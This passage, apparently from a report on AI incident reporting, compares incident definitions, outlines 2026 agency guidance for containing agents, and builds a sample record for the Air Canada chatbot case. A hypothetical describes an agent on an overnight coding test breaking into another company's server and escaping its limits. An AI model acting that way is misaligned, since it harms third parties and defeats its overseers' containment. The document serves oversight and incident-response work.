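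| Japan AI Safety Institute's approach book | Behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what society or the organisation will tolerate | Ratings for observability and controllability | Executives, security teams and administrators |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Cybersecurity risks and uses of AI | Priorities for AI within the Cybersecurity Framework | Organisations that adopt AI |
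| OECD's reporting framework | Harm from the development, use or malfunction of AI | Common criteria for describing incidents | Governments and those who report to them |

The security documents mostly add things to protect, while the harm documents add reasons to act. In-Q-Tel's definition easily covers a wrong dose but does not fit the Arup fraud well, because the deepfake tool worked as its users intended. The Japanese definition depends on what society will tolerate, so two honest teams could apply it differently to the same hiring model.

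### The October 2026 guidance

The most specific official guidance is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA built it on the 2025 edition and the Cybersecurity Framework, and divided ten voluntary practices into five stages:

| Stage | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Set up technical controls; get staff and procedures ready |
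| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

If a developer leaves an agent working on a coding test overnight and it breaks into another company's server, the developer's monitors should catch the intrusion, and staff should stop the agent and keep its records. Before restarting the test, they have to show that the agent can't get out again, which is a different task from restoring a backup. They should then contact the other company, tell the government and publish lessons for others.

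The last stage, reporting to three audiences, departs most clearly from SP 800-61, which treats communication with outsiders as part of responding and recovering rather than as a separate stage. The agencies also advise developers to rehearse reporting in drills and to set up a channel for reports from affected third parties.

In its announcement, NSA (2026) writes that control incidents involve actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the definition in the agencies' guidance also covers actions that affect nobody outside the organisation. A developer that read only the announcement might not record an agent that escaped its limits and did nothing further, although the guidance is meant to catch such warning signs.

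Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (TechRadar, 3 December 2026) that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do not appear to have replied yet.

The practices on affected parties and incoming reports partly address the needs of people and companies harmed by an agent. A company whose server an agent has broken into can also follow SP 800-61, which treats the break-in as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. But both forms of help assume that the victim can find out who was running the agent. The company's logs might show an intruder without showing that it came from a developer's overnight test, and the company can't use the developer's reporting channel until the developer contacts it. A person who loses money because an agent made an unauthorised payment has even less help, because SP 800-61 was never meant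 for individuals.

### NIST's plans for SP 800-61

NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop, on 2 November. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part in the workshop. In the report's summary, NIST lists updates to its incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61, as a key area for future work. It also wants to explore new resources to help model developers prepare, and to work on monitoring, evidence and information sharing.

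The summary describes harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". In May, Raunak and Cihon had named only misuse and malfunction. Adding "unintended actions" covers Anthropic's examples, in which an agent works properly but still does something nobody wanted.

NIST gives no date for a new edition and doesn't commit to a new definition, but it plans to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. That list omits people who never used the system, such as Robert Williams in Detroit. Although they would have no duties in an incident, someone else would have duties to them, and the update would be a natural place to specify who.

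### Why one form may not be enough

A new edition could easily add a few boxes to an incident form. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, thinks people often confuse three activities that such a form might serve. His slides, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate them like this:

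| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the problem |
| Timing | Continuous | After the incident, within a set period | As soon as somebody identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between all those involved | Usually from industry to an authority | Between all those involved |
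| Main participants | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the hospital chatbot case, the response team needs the patient's name and telephone number within minutes, because somebody has to stop the patient taking the medicine. A regulator needs a reliable account of what happened and how many people were at risk, which may take days. Other hospitals need the model's name and the kind of question that produced the error, but should not be told who the patient was. A form that collected all this at once would be too slow for the response team and would reveal too much to other hospitals.

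Meserole warns against schemes in which sharing a weakness accidentally triggers a duty to report it, since companies would then share less. He also warns against deadlines too short for proper analysis and against assuming that a reporting law gives anyone the ability to respond. The forum's members have an interest in keeping voluntary sharing separate from regulation, but the first warning is still sensible, as long as a company can't avoid reporting a serious incident by calling it information sharing.

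Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, makes a related argument about ordinary cybersecurity, that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. But with separate forms, staff who describe the same failure three times will make mistakes, and researchers will struggle to match the versions. An organisation could instead keep one internal record and send each recipient only the fields they need.

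### A sample record

The record below describes the case of Air Canada's chatbot from the airline's point of view. It keeps the NIST fields, allows "none" as an attack vector, and adds four more fields. The entry for cause separates known causes from possible ones, as the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy does.

| Field | Entry | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| **NIST fields** | | |
| Cybersecurity incident | No, on the narrow reading of the 2025 definition | Response, reporting |
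| Attack vector | None | Response, sharing |
| Functional impact | None | Response |
| Information impact | None | Response |
| Recoverability | Regular | Response |
| Detection | A customer claimed a refund on 17 November 2022 and sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023 | Response, sharing |
| Containment | On 8 February 2023 an employee said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot; date of any change unknown | Response, reporting |
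| **Added fields** | | |
| Harm | Financial: the customer paid for two flights, expecting a partial refund; in February 2024 a tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees | Reporting |
| Affected people | One known; number of other passengers who received the same advice unknown | Response, reporting; share only the number |
| Cause | Known: the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy. Possible: a language model invented the rule, or an employee wrote it into a script | All three |
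| AI role | Source of the false advice; neither the target of an attack nor an attacker's tool | Reporting, sharing |

A manager who saw only the impact ratings would have no reason to act. The added fields show that the airline needs to search old conversations for the same promise and find out where the rule came from. Both tasks come from entries marked "unknown" or "possible", so a form that required definite answers would have hidden them.

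The record has no overall severity score. In CISA's method, the other inputs outweighed even the highest mark for harm to a person, so it is safer to rate harm separately and let either the harm rating or the NIST ratings raise a case's priority. A case with one overcharged customer would still rank low. If the search found 5,000 more, the harm rating would rise while every NIST rating stayed the same.

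The extra work should be small for ordinary security incidents, because someone handling a phishing email can just enter "no AI involved". The harder problem, for AI failures, is deciding who fills in the form. A security analyst can find the chatbot's logs but probably doesn't know that a grieving passenger is disputing a fare with customer service. The employee handling that dispute knows about it but has never seen an incident form.
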